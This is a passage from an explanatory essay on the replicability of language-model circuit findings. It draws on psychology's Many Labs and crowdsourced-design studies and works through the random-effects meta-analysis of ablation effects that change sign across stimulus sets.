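A head in an early layer can send its output to hundreds of later components, and a discovery method might select only one of those connections. Researchers who score the circuit by individual connections preserve that one and replace the signal on all the others, while those who score it by whole components preserve all of the head's outgoing connections, including the ones the method rejected.

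Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the connections common to all five versions of the copying task. In Pythia-1.4B, this shared core had an accuracy of about 0.12 when scored by connections and about 0.97 when scored by whole components. Scoring by whole components inflated accuracy least in Pythia-70M, by 0.22.

Scoring whole components makes an incomplete circuit look complete. It also hides what the differing connections contribute, because the test restores most of the rejected ones.

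### How far the two studies conflict

The frequency study has a pattern similar to Rai and colleagues' one-way transfers. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included more of the connections that common words need. Rai and colleagues kept all circuits at 5% of connections, so size can't explain their result in the same way. Still, the frequency result shows that one-way transfer can occur when both sets of prompts follow the same rule, so Rai and colleagues' 86 one-way pairs are weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

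However, copying follows the same rule whether a word is rare or common, so the models had little need for a separate mechanism for each frequency band. Finding one mechanism there doesn't show that Qwen looks up the first and eighth boxes in the same way, so both studies could be right about their own prompts. Still, the frequency study shows that we can't infer a difference in mechanism from a difference in structure alone.

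### The answer depends on the unit

Whether two prompts seem to share a mechanism also depends on the size of the components in the circuit. Li and Subramani found an 88.6% overlap between a task's shared circuit and the circuits for individual prompts when they used whole heads and MLP layers. When they used individual neurons inside the MLP layers, the median overlap fell to 3.9%. But those neurons were much more specific to their task. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating the neuron circuits of other tasks.

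Neither overlap figure establishes whether different prompts use different mechanisms. Two prompts can share an MLP layer but use different neurons within it, so their computations may differ even when component overlap is high. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Different neurons can also do equivalent work, so low neuron overlap doesn't prove that the computations differ.

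In one comparison, the circuits depended more on the discovery method than on the task. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods, EAP-IG and the newer relevance patching. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores every connection by the average effect of ablating it, instead of choosing which connections to keep, and compares two kinds of prompt by the rank correlation of their scores. Because the scores keep their signs, a connection that is very helpful for one kind of prompt and very harmful for the other lowers the correlation. Sun calls a model stable on a task if the average correlation between subtasks exceeds a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the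 researcher considers.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand (one to eight). At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, such as sums whose operands have equal length and sums whose first operand is longer. The number of families is sensitive to the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, and 80% of the possible families emerged between 0.58 and 0.79. To interpret a correlation of 0.6, we would need to know how strongly two samples of the same subtask correlate.

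The model's accuracy gives some independent support for these families. It was 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit number and 47% in the reverse order. A model that treated addition as commutative should do equally well on both. But a single mechanism that works less reliably in one order could also produce this gap. Sun acknowledges that circuits with different scores may implement the same algorithm.

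### Several circuits can pass the same test

If either of two heads can copy the right name without the other, a circuit with either one alone is faithful. A method that removes parts one at a time will drop whichever head it tests first, because the other can still copy the name. The remaining head then appears necessary. A tiny difference between datasets can change the order of removal and therefore which head ends up in the circuit.

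An explanation is non-identifiable when the available evidence can't single it out. Méloux and colleagues (ICLR 2025) showed how common this is in networks trained on logical functions, which were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the results, a single network could have several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

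The argument applies to the criteria for accepting a circuit as well as to the discovery method. If a circuit only has to reproduce the model's behaviour, better estimates of each connection's effect will not help researchers choose between two circuits that both do so. They would need further requirements, such as predicting what happens when they ablate both heads together.

### Guaranteeing the structure of a circuit

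A discovery method can at least make its choice of components depend less on a few prompts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each prompt with probability p, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this many times. Their method includes a component in the circuit if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it, and excludes it if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise, it makes no decision.

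This gives a guarantee for a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces a prompt. Suppose someone makes r edits. With probability p^r, a run deletes every edited prompt, and the edits then make no difference to that run. So the edits can change the share of runs that include a component by at most 1 − p^r. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as

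τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives Anani and colleagues' formula for the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers five edits. The shares are estimates from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence. In tests on GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or higher accuracy.

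A change of dataset involves far more than five edits. In the example of the head with mixed effects, changing the split from 70/30 to 30/70 would mean replacing 40 of every 100 prompts. To cover 40 edits with τ = 0.95, p would have to be about 0.985, so each run would use only one or two of the 100 prompts.

The guarantee also covers whether a component belongs to the circuit, not the sign of its effect. A certified circuit can combine two mechanisms if the dataset includes prompts that use each, and other circuits may work equally well.

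### An experiment that could separate the positions

Questions about the third and eighth boxes in Qwen would make a good test case. The two circuits failed to transfer in both directions, and the third-box circuit scored only 0.39 on questions about the eighth box. Researchers could find at least five circuits for each position from fresh samples of prompts, keep them all the same size, and score them by connections. They would then identify the connections that recur in most circuits for one position but not in those for the other. The two positions in the dispute predict different results:

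| Test | Different mechanisms | Interchangeable circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Run a circuit on the other kind of question | It loses more than a circuit from another sample of the same kind | It loses about the same |
| Add one position's distinctive connections to the shared core | Accuracy rises mainly for that position | Accuracy rises for both |
| Ablate those connections in the full model | Accuracy falls mainly for that position | Accuracy falls little, or similarly for both |

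The first test replaces Rai and colleagues' noise floor with one that includes variation in circuit discovery. The last test needs a follow-up that ablates both sets together, in case the model has backup routes. If ablating either set alone does little but ablating both damages both kinds of answer, the two sets are probably interchangeable.

Researchers also need to know that their tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating most of the attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP layers did the reverse.

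They then ran the same discovery and transfer tests on those six models. Transfer efficiency between the two rules averaged −0.06, compared with 0.81 or more between frequency bands. The control is much simpler than entity binding in Qwen, so the tests might still miss subtler differences there.

If a head's effect on the right answer changes sign between two kinds of prompt, researchers can test whether one description of the head fits both. For example, if the head suppresses whatever word it attends to, ablating it should raise that word's logit on both kinds of prompt. If ablation raises the attended word's logit on one kind and lowers it on the other, that description is wrong, and the head may be doing something different on each.

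## What did Many Labs and similar projects find?

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when many published effects shrank or vanished after other researchers repeated the experiments. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports that effects in large replication projects in psychology and economics have averaged about half their published size. Part of the gap comes from journals' preference for striking results, which inflates published effects much as selecting attention heads for their large effects inflates estimates of those effects.

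*Kinds of Replication* (Derksen and Morawski, 2022) describes two main ways to repeat a study. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis in a different way, for example with another task or measure. Testing a circuit on new prompts from the original templates resembles a direct replication, and testing it on prompts of another kind resembles a conceptual one.

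A direct replication may fail because the original result was a fluke. But some psychologists argue that behaviour is so sensitive to culture and circumstances that the same procedure can have different effects in different places. To measure this variation, researchers had to run the same procedure in many places at once.

### One protocol, many sites

In a Many Labs project, the coordinators choose a set of published effects and write a single protocol, which dozens of research groups run on their own participants. Because the procedure is the same everywhere, any differences between sites that are larger than chance would produce must come from the participants or the setting.

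The first project, *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), tested 13 effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. Twenty-five of the samples were from the United States, and 27 took part in a laboratory rather than online. Everyone completed the same short series of experiments in a web browser. One experiment tested anchoring by asking people to guess quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, after they saw a number that was far too high or far too low. Another tested whether photographs containing an American flag make people's political views more conservative.

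Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, including anchoring. One received weak support, and two, including the flag effect, did not replicate. Whether participants were American, and whether they took part online, made little difference to the size of most effects. According to *Psychology, replication & beyond*, most effects showed either no variation between sites or a small to moderate amount, and effect sizes varied more between effects than between sites.

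The second project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), was much larger. It tested 28 published findings on 125 samples, with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Each finding was tested on about half of the samples, using protocols that reviewers had checked in advance. Fifteen findings replicated, meaning the effect was statistically significant and in the original direction. Fourteen still did under a much stricter threshold (p < 0.0001).

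Klein and colleagues again found that results depended more on the effect than on the sample or setting. The order of the tasks made very little difference, and neither did whether people were tested online or in a laboratory. They also compared samples from "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) with samples from less WEIRD ones. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of the 28 effects differed between the two groups.

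Two further projects used the same approach to study narrower questions. Many Labs 3 (2016) examined whether results depend on when in the semester students take part. Many Labs 4 (2022) failed to replicate an effect of reminding people of their own death, whether or not the original authors were involved.

Registered Replication Reports are similar projects in which many laboratories repeat one published study according to a plan registered in advance. One report tested the claim that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. In these reports, 30% of the effects replicated, compared with 77% in the first Many Labs project. *Psychology, replication & beyond* suggests that the choice of studies explains part of the gap, because the Many Labs coordinators knew that some of the effects they chose had already replicated.

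### Where the variation between sites is

The effects that differ between sites are mostly the larger ones. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) concluded in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* that such heterogeneity is unlikely when the average true effect is zero and becomes more likely as the average grows.

This matters for reversals because an average effect of zero can mean either that the effect is absent everywhere or that it is positive at some sites and negative at others. In the second case, the effect would vary a great deal between sites. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues' result therefore suggests that when a direct replication finds no effect on average, there is usually no effect at the individual sites either.

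The same reasoning doesn't apply to individual people, because each site reports an average over its participants. That average can hide opposite effects, just as an average over prompts can.

### Fifteen teams, five hypotheses

Many Labs projects hold the materials constant and vary the people. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, did the opposite. They asked 15 research teams to design new tests of five hypotheses from unpublished studies. Each hypothesis had 12 or 13 sets of materials, including the original set, for a total of 64.

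The teams didn't know the original methods or results. They saw only neutral questions, such as whether people have more, less or the same trust in negotiators who make extreme first offers. Landy and colleagues randomly assigned about 7,500 online participants to the different materials, so differences in results between designs could not come from differences between groups of people. They then repeated everything with a second sample of about the same size.

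They measured most effects in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. These are the results for the four hypotheses measured this way, where a positive number agrees with the original study and tau measures the spread of true effects across designs:

| Hypothesis | Mean effect, first sample | Tau, first sample | Mean effect, second sample | Tau, second sample |
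|---|---|---|---|---|
| People report automatic prejudice in themselves | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| People morally praise those who keep working without needing the money | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Breaking a sports league's rules on drugs seems worse than breaking the law | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The fifth hypothesis was that people who judge actions by rules instead of consequences are happier. The average correlation was only 0.06 in the first sample and 0.03 in the second.

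For four of the five hypotheses, materials from at least two teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In the second sample, this happened for three of the five. The narrowest range of effects for any hypothesis was −0.37 to +0.26.

Noise can't explain most of this spread, because the same materials gave similar results in both samples, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 64 sets. Thirteen sets changed direction, although many of those effects were probably close to zero.

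A successful direct replication can be misleading. When Landy and colleagues combined the two samples, all five original effects replicated with their original materials. But across all the designs, they found good support for only two hypotheses, those about extreme offers and needless work.

The original study of the prejudice hypothesis, for example, asked people whether they agreed with statements like one saying that they "sometimes" have prejudiced gut reactions they don't endorse. The effect was the distance between the average answer and the scale's neutral midpoint. Landy and colleagues suggest that qualifiers like "sometimes" may have made the statements too easy to agree with. A blunter statement could push the average below the midpoint, changing the sign of the effect, even if people saw themselves the same way. The reversal of the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 is a similar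 case.

Landy and colleagues also tested whether some teams were better at designing experiments. Which team created a design did not predict the size of its effect. Designs that independent scientists rated as more informative tended to agree more with the original studies (a correlation of 0.31), but the overall results were much the same without the 18 lowest-rated sets.

Scientists could partly foresee the results. Landy and colleagues showed the materials to 141 researchers, whose average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the observed effects in the first sample. Some of that accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were plausible, but the researchers also predicted better than chance which designs would give larger effects for the same hypothesis, so the variation between designs is not entirely arbitrary.

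### Forty-five designs for one question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, studied a single question in more depth, whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 designs that research teams had submitted, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. The 18,123 online participants, about 400 per design, were randomly assigned to a design and to its competition or control condition.

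The teams had to use real monetary incentives and could not deceive participants, but they could decide what counted as competition and as moral behaviour. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competition condition earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. The team measured immorality by how much participants exaggerated. In another, people competed at positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much money to give to charity. In a third, the team awarded symbolic medals and measured whether participants then raised or lowered the payments of others in their group.

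On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, with an effect of about −0.085. The standard deviation of the true effect across designs (tau) was 0.185 when Huber and colleagues used each team's own analysis, and 0.169 when they analysed every experiment in the same way. This variation is about twice as large as the average effect, and differences in analysis can't account for it.

At the 5% level, the teams' own analyses gave eight significant negative effects and two significant positive ones. The standardised analysis gave seven negative and two positive. If all 45 designs had a true effect of −0.085 and the average standard error of 0.108, we would expect only about 0.1 significant positive results, not two. If the true effects are instead normally distributed around −0.085 with a standard deviation (tau) of 0.169, competition would make behaviour more moral in about 31%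 of designs. Most of those effects would be too small to detect with 400 participants.

Collecting more data with one design would not solve this problem. Huber and colleagues calculated that if a design were chosen at random from the 45, 95% of estimates would fall between −0.477 and 0.308. Even with an unlimited number of participants, the range would still run from −0.415 to 0.246, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of design.

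Before data collection, each team rated the quality of ten other designs from 0 to 10, and these ratings explained none of the variation in effects. Huber and colleagues afterwards coded three features of the designs: the type of moral behaviour, whether winning earned money, and whether immoral behaviour helped people win. These features explained only 3% to 6% of the variation.

In four designs, participants dropped out at different rates in the competition and control conditions, which can bias a comparison. A simple check could find this flaw, but general ratings of quality did not reflect it. Allowing for it reduced tau from 0.169 to 0.153 in the standardised analysis and weakened the average effect to −0.066.

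### Population, design and analysis

Holzmeister and colleagues brought this evidence together by separating three kinds of heterogeneity. Population heterogeneity arises from who takes part, design heterogeneity from how researchers set up the study, and analytical heterogeneity from how they analyse the data. To measure one kind, researchers need to vary it while holding the other two constant.

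Many Labs 1 to 4 and nine Registered Replication Reports isolate the effect of the population. Holzmeister and colleagues found only two papers suitable for isolating the effect of design, one by Landy and colleagues and one by Huber and colleagues. To isolate the effect of analysis, they used three papers in which many analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data. In the best known, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Most teams found that referees do, but some did not.

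They compared the three kinds using H, the factor by which a study's standard error would have to grow to cover the variation between studies as well. An H of 1 means no heterogeneity, and an H of 2 means that the usual standard error is only half as large as it should be:

| Kind | Estimates | Papers | Median H | Range of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 13 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 |
| Design | 11 | 2 | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 |
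| Analytical | 5 | 3 | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 |

The last two rows rest on very little evidence. Ten of the 11 design estimates come from Landy and colleagues, who tested each of their five hypotheses twice, so the row covers only six research questions. The highest analytical estimate, 12.69, comes from the red-card study and falls to 2.72 without two outlying analyses. Holzmeister and colleagues' method probably understates analytical heterogeneity, because analysts who share the same data do not produce independent results. Critics argue that such studies overstate it, because analysts may interpret a vague question differently.

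H also exaggerates the contrast between population and design, because it measures the variation between studies relative to sampling error. Larger studies have less sampling error, so the same tau gives a higher H. The average sample in the first Many Labs project had 176 people, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 for a comparison of two equal groups. At that size, a tau of 0.06 gives an H of 1.08. With 600 people, roughly the number in each of Landy and colleagues' two-group designs, the same tau gives an H of 1.24.

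Comparing tau itself is therefore fairer. Where studies reported effects in Cohen's d, the median tau was 0.06 across populations and 0.23 across designs. Effects still varied about four times as much across designs, but a difference of that size is easier to believe than the gap between 1.08 and 3.36 might suggest.

Designs also vary more when the question is broad. "Does competition affect moral behaviour?" covers cheating, charity and generosity, so 45 teams unsurprisingly found different effects. Huber and colleagues reply that published studies make equally broad claims from much narrower evidence. They cite a well-known experiment in which people were more willing to let a mouse die for money when they were in a market. From this, the researchers drew conclusions about whether markets erode moral values. Researchers who call a head a "context head" after testing it on false statements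 about capitals are also making a broad claim from narrow evidence.

### Is the variation between populations really small?

The strongest objections concern the low estimate for populations. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) replied to Holzmeister and colleagues in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*. They argued that any such estimate depends on which people the researchers could have sampled. If all the samples are similar, the estimate will be small however much people differ elsewhere. Holzmeister and colleagues had raised the same concern themselves, since most of the samples were university students in Western countries. Many of the replications also found no effect, so there was little effect that could vary between populations.

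Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, examined this problem in Many Labs 2. The United States accounted for 39% of participants, and the rest came mostly from universities and online panels in other countries. Ninety-one percent of the samples scored below 0.15 on a scale of cultural distance from the United States that reaches about 0.3 worldwide.

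The division into WEIRD and less WEIRD countries was also crude. Chile counted as WEIRD, along with Germany and Sweden, while Uruguay did not. For some effects, it was unclear what result to expect outside the original setting. One experiment tested whether people associate the north or south of a city with wealth. This depends on local geography, so a different result elsewhere need not contradict the theory behind the experiment.

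Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated projects like Many Labs 2 and found that they had little power to detect cultural differences. In their simulations, an effect could weaken or disappear with cultural distance from the United States, but not reverse. A reversal would be easier to detect because it is a larger difference, though only if enough samples came from cultures where it occurred. When they reanalysed the real data with a continuous measure of cultural distance, Many Labs 2's conclusions did not change much. The project therefore gives good evidence that its effects are similar across broadly similar groups, but weak evidence about more culturally distant ones.

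Even the modest variation in these projects may matter. Goldberg and van der Linden argue in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications* that differences between samples in Many Labs 2 have consequences for failed replications and for the statistical power of new studies. In *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2017) point out that large projects have usually tried to eliminate heterogeneity or made it impossible to assess, but they still found a non-trivial amount. A shared protocol removes differences in materials, so low heterogeneity in a Many Labs project can't show that a finding would survive new materials.

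### What would the three kinds be in a language model?

The division into population, design and analysis also suggests a way to sort disagreements about circuits. The comparison is only an analogy:

| Kind | In psychology | Closest counterpart for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The people who take part | The model and the random seed of its training |
| Design | Tasks, questions and setting | The stimulus set |
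| Analytical | Statistical choices | The metric, the type of ablation and the threshold for including connections |

On this reading, the sign changes of heads 9.3 and 13.5 are design heterogeneity, since only the prompts changed. The lack of specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B would be population heterogeneity, and Mahale's 15,840 analyses mostly measured analytical heterogeneity. Adding prompts from the same templates is like adding participants to one of Huber and colleagues' 45 designs. It makes the estimate more precise but provides no more information about the other designs.

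The analogy is weakest for the sample. In psychology, participants are clearly distinct from materials, and sampling error comes from the participants. In a circuit study, it comes from the prompts, which are also the materials, so researchers have to decide which changes to a prompt make a new stimulus set. And a study of one model has only one participant, however many prompts it uses.

Populations of models are also harder to compare than populations of people. Psychologists can measure anchoring in anyone, but head 9.3 of Gemma-2b has no obvious counterpart in GPT-2, or even in a copy of Gemma-2b trained from a different seed. To test whether a head's effect varies between models, researchers first have to match heads by what they do. If they match them by the effect they want to study, they will hide some of the variation. The available models are not independent draws from a population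 either, since many share an architecture or much of their training text.

Ablation does not fit neatly into the analytical row either. Replacing a head's output with zero instead of an average changes the intervention itself, so the model may compute something different. In that respect, the type of ablation is closer to a design choice than to a psychologist's choice of statistics, which comes after the experiment and can't change what the participants did. The metric is purely analytical if researchers compute it from the same saved outputs.

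Some of the differences favour interpretability. People remember earlier tasks, which is one reason Landy and colleagues gave each participant only one version of each test. A researcher can run the same model on every stimulus set with every type of ablation, without one run affecting the next. This makes it much easier to vary one choice at a time and to measure how the choices interact.

We can't assume that the three kinds of variation are the same size in language models as in psychology. A median tau of 0.06 between groups of people is no reason to expect similar results from different models, and stimulus sets may matter more or less than questionnaires do. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues' objection also applies here, because a narrow range of prompts, such as Mahale's two variants, will make the variation between prompts look small.

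## How does meta-analysis describe effects that change sign?

Meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies, usually into an average. An average can be misleading when the effects have different signs, but the model that produces it also estimates how much the true effects vary. We can use that variation to work out how often the sign should change on new stimulus sets.

Here is an invented example. Researchers ablate one head on six stimulus sets and measure the change in the logit difference, with a standard error of 0.10 on each set:

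| Stimulus set | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.80 | +0.60 to +1.00 |
| B | +0.55 | +0.35 to +0.75 |
| C | +0.40 | +0.20 to +0.60 |
| D | +0.10 | −0.10 to +0.30 |
| E | −0.25 | −0.45 to −0.05 |
| F | −0.40 | −0.60 to −0.20 |

A positive effect means the model does better without the head, so the head hurts performance on sets A, B and C and helps on E and F. The sign of its effect on D is unclear.

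### Assuming one true effect

The simplest model, called the common-effect model, assumes that the head has the same true effect μ on every set and that the estimates differ only through sampling error:

y_i = μ + e_i

Here y_i is the estimate from set i, and e_i is an error with variance σ_i², the square of the standard error. The best estimate of μ is a weighted average in which more precise estimates count for more:

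μ̂ = sum of w_i y_i / sum of w_i, with w_i = 1/σ_i²

All six weights are 1/0.01 = 100, so the weighted average equals the ordinary mean, 0.20. Its standard error is 1/√600, or 0.041, which puts the average 4.9 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.28. None of the six estimates lies inside that interval, but anyone who saw only these pooled results would conclude that the head reliably does a little harm.

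Cochran's Q measures how badly the assumption of a single effect fits:

Q = sum of w_i (y_i − μ̂)²

If sampling error were the only source of variation, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of sets. In the example that would be about 5, but Q is 109.5, so the six sets clearly do not share one true effect.

### Letting the true effect vary

The random-effects model adds a term for the variation between sets:

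y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Now μ is the average true effect in a population of stimulus sets, and u_i is the true effect on set i minus that average. The variance of u_i is τ², so τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. Adding prompts to a set makes e_i smaller but leaves u_i unchanged.

A standard way to estimate τ², due to DerSimonian and Laird, starts from the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value:

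τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (sum of w_i − sum of w_i² / sum of w_i)

If the result is negative, researchers set it to zero. In the example, τ² = (109.5 − 5) / (600 − 100) = 0.209, so tau is 0.46. When all standard errors are equal, the formula subtracts the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the estimates. Here that is 0.219 − 0.010, which leaves 0.209 as the variance of the true effects.

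The weights change to 1/(σ_i² + τ²), which prevents one huge dataset from dominating the average. If researchers measured set A with 100 times as many prompts, its standard error would fall to 0.01, and the common-effect average would rise from 0.20 to 0.77. The random-effects average would stay near 0.20, because even a very precise estimate for set A is evidence about only one set.

With all standard errors back at 0.10, the random-effects average is also 0.20, but its standard error is √(0.219/6), or 0.19, which is almost five times the earlier figure. With only six sets, analysts usually replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.57, from the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the mean then runs from −0.29 to 0.69, so we can't tell whether the head helps or hurts on average. Even with unlimited prompts on all six sets, the standard error would still be 0.19. Halving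 it would take about 24 sets.

### What to expect on the next set

The interval for the mean describes our uncertainty about an average over many sets. A researcher who wants to know what the head will do on one new set needs a prediction interval, which adds the variation between sets:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean. In the example this gives 0.20 ± 2.57 × 0.50, or −1.07 to 1.47. (Some analysts use k − 2 degrees of freedom, which makes it slightly wider.) With more and more sets, the interval for the mean would shrink towards a single point, but the prediction interval would only shrink to about −0.70 to 1.10, assuming the same mean and tau. The true effects really are that spread out.

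A prediction interval that includes zero shows that reversals are plausible, but not how common they are. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the share below zero is

Φ(−μ/τ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For the example, Φ(−0.20/0.46) is about 0.33, so the head should help on roughly a third of comparable stimulus sets. Researchers can also use a threshold other than zero to exclude trivial reversals. By the same calculation, about 19% of true effects lie below −0.2.

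The statisticians Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele have promoted this kind of summary. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication and Meta-analysis* used it to compare two bodies of evidence on whether babies prefer the way adults talk to infants. Besides the two averages, the study reported the percentages of true effects above zero and above 0.2. It included these percentages because, when effects vary a lot, two averages can differ noticeably through that variation alone, or look alike despite important differences in the evidence.

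A second version of the method doesn't need the normal distribution to calculate the share. Simply counting the negative estimates would not do, because sampling error spreads estimates out more than the true effects. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study*, which compares effects between countries, gives the correction:

calibrated effect = μ̂ + (y_i − μ̂) × √(τ² / (τ² + σ_i²))

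Calibration pulls each estimate towards the mean until the spread matches tau. Researchers then calculate the share of calibrated effects beyond the threshold. In the six-set example the multiplier is 0.98, so the estimates barely move, with set F going from −0.40 to −0.39. Two of the six calibrated effects are below zero, which again gives 33%. The same two are also below −0.2, so the share below that threshold is also 33%, compared with 19% under the normal distribution. With six sets, the answer can depend heavily on which version researchers use.

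### Why I² grows with the number of prompts

Papers that report heterogeneity often give I², which Higgins and Thompson (2002), in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis*, proposed along with H. Both come from Q:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

H = √(Q / (k − 1))

I² is the proportion of the variation in estimates that comes from differences in true effects rather than sampling error. In the example, I² is 104.5/109.5, or 95%, and H is 4.7. Holzmeister and colleagues cite common I² benchmarks of 25%, 50% and 75% for small, medium and large heterogeneity, which correspond to H values of 1.15, 1.41 and 2.

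These benchmarks are a poor guide for circuits because I², like H, rises as sampling error falls, and researchers can always run more prompts. If all sets have the same standard error σ, I² is roughly τ²/(τ² + σ²). Suppose that tau is 0.1 and that effects on single prompts have a standard deviation of 1:

| Prompts per set | Standard error | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 80% |
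| 2,500 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The true effects are the same in every row. If their mean is 0.5, they almost never fall below zero, even where I² is 99%. Conversely, if the standard error in the six-set example were 0.46, I² would be only about 50%, but a third of the true effects would still be negative. *Undue reliance on I² in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008) made the same point about medical trials by artificially enlarging the trials in a real meta-analysis.

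Readers can tell from the mean (0.20) and tau (0.46) that sign changes are likely, but they can't tell this from I² (95%) alone.

### Prompts as a sample

Psychologists who study language faced a version of this problem long before researchers studied circuits in language models. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A standard analysis averages each person's times for nouns and for verbs, then tests whether the difference is large compared with the variation between people. But if the chosen nouns are unusually short, everyone will read them faster. Adding participants then makes the result more statistically significant, but provides no more evidence that people read other nouns faster than verbs.

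Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in a 1973 paper, though Coleman had raised the problem in 1964 (R-bloggers, *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*). The name refers to the distinction between fixed and random factors. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) explains in general terms that a random factor is a sample from a larger population, while researchers choose the values of a fixed factor deliberately. The analysis above treats people as random and words as fixed, so its conclusions apply to other people but not to other words.

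In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments to see how often different tests find an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the words as random gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account, despite many warnings. For example, studies of racial attitudes show participants photographs of particular Black and white people and draw conclusions about reactions to the two groups. The remedy is a mixed model with random terms for both participants and stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out such models for designs where every participant sees every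 stimulus and those where different participants see different stimuli.

For an ablation study, the simplest such model has the same form as the random-effects model, with templates in place of stimulus sets:

effect on prompt p from template j = μ + u_j + e_jp

Suppose researchers generate 10,000 prompts from 15 templates, the true effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and effects within a template have a standard deviation of 1. If they treat the 10,000 prompts as independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.01. If they treat the templates as a sample, the standard error is √(0.3²/15 + 1/10,000), or about 0.08. The second figure is the right one for a claim about sentences of this general kind.

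Treating stimuli as fixed is sometimes legitimate, however, according to R-bloggers. It is the right choice for a claim about only those 15 templates. Similarly, the average effect over these six stimulus sets is clearly positive, and z = 4.9 is a fair measure of the evidence for that. But it is a fallacy to use this z as evidence about other stimulus sets.

If the data cover several language models, researchers can add one term for the model and another for each combination of model and template. The second term accounts for templates that change the effect's sign in one model but not in others.

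### Signs across 126 software agents

In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI agents that fix software bugs. Each agent combines a language model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. The researchers collected 64,380 attempts from 126 of these combinations and asked whether a behaviour that correlates with success in one also does so in others.

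They treated each combination as one study. For continuous measures, such as the share of steps that produce an error, the effect size was the rank-biserial correlation r. If we pick one successful and one failed attempt at random, r is the probability that the successful one has the lower value minus the probability that it has the higher value. A positive r therefore means that lower values go with success. These are some of the results for the 119 combinations that had enough successes and failures:

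| Behaviour | Combinations with positive r | Combinations with negative r | Average r | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 111 | 4 | +0.320 | 91% |
| Share of actions that explore the code | 61 | 44 | +0.018 | 89% |
| Share of actions that run tests | 29 | 55 | −0.036 | 76% |
| Share of steps with errors | 47 | 48 | +0.006 | 69% |

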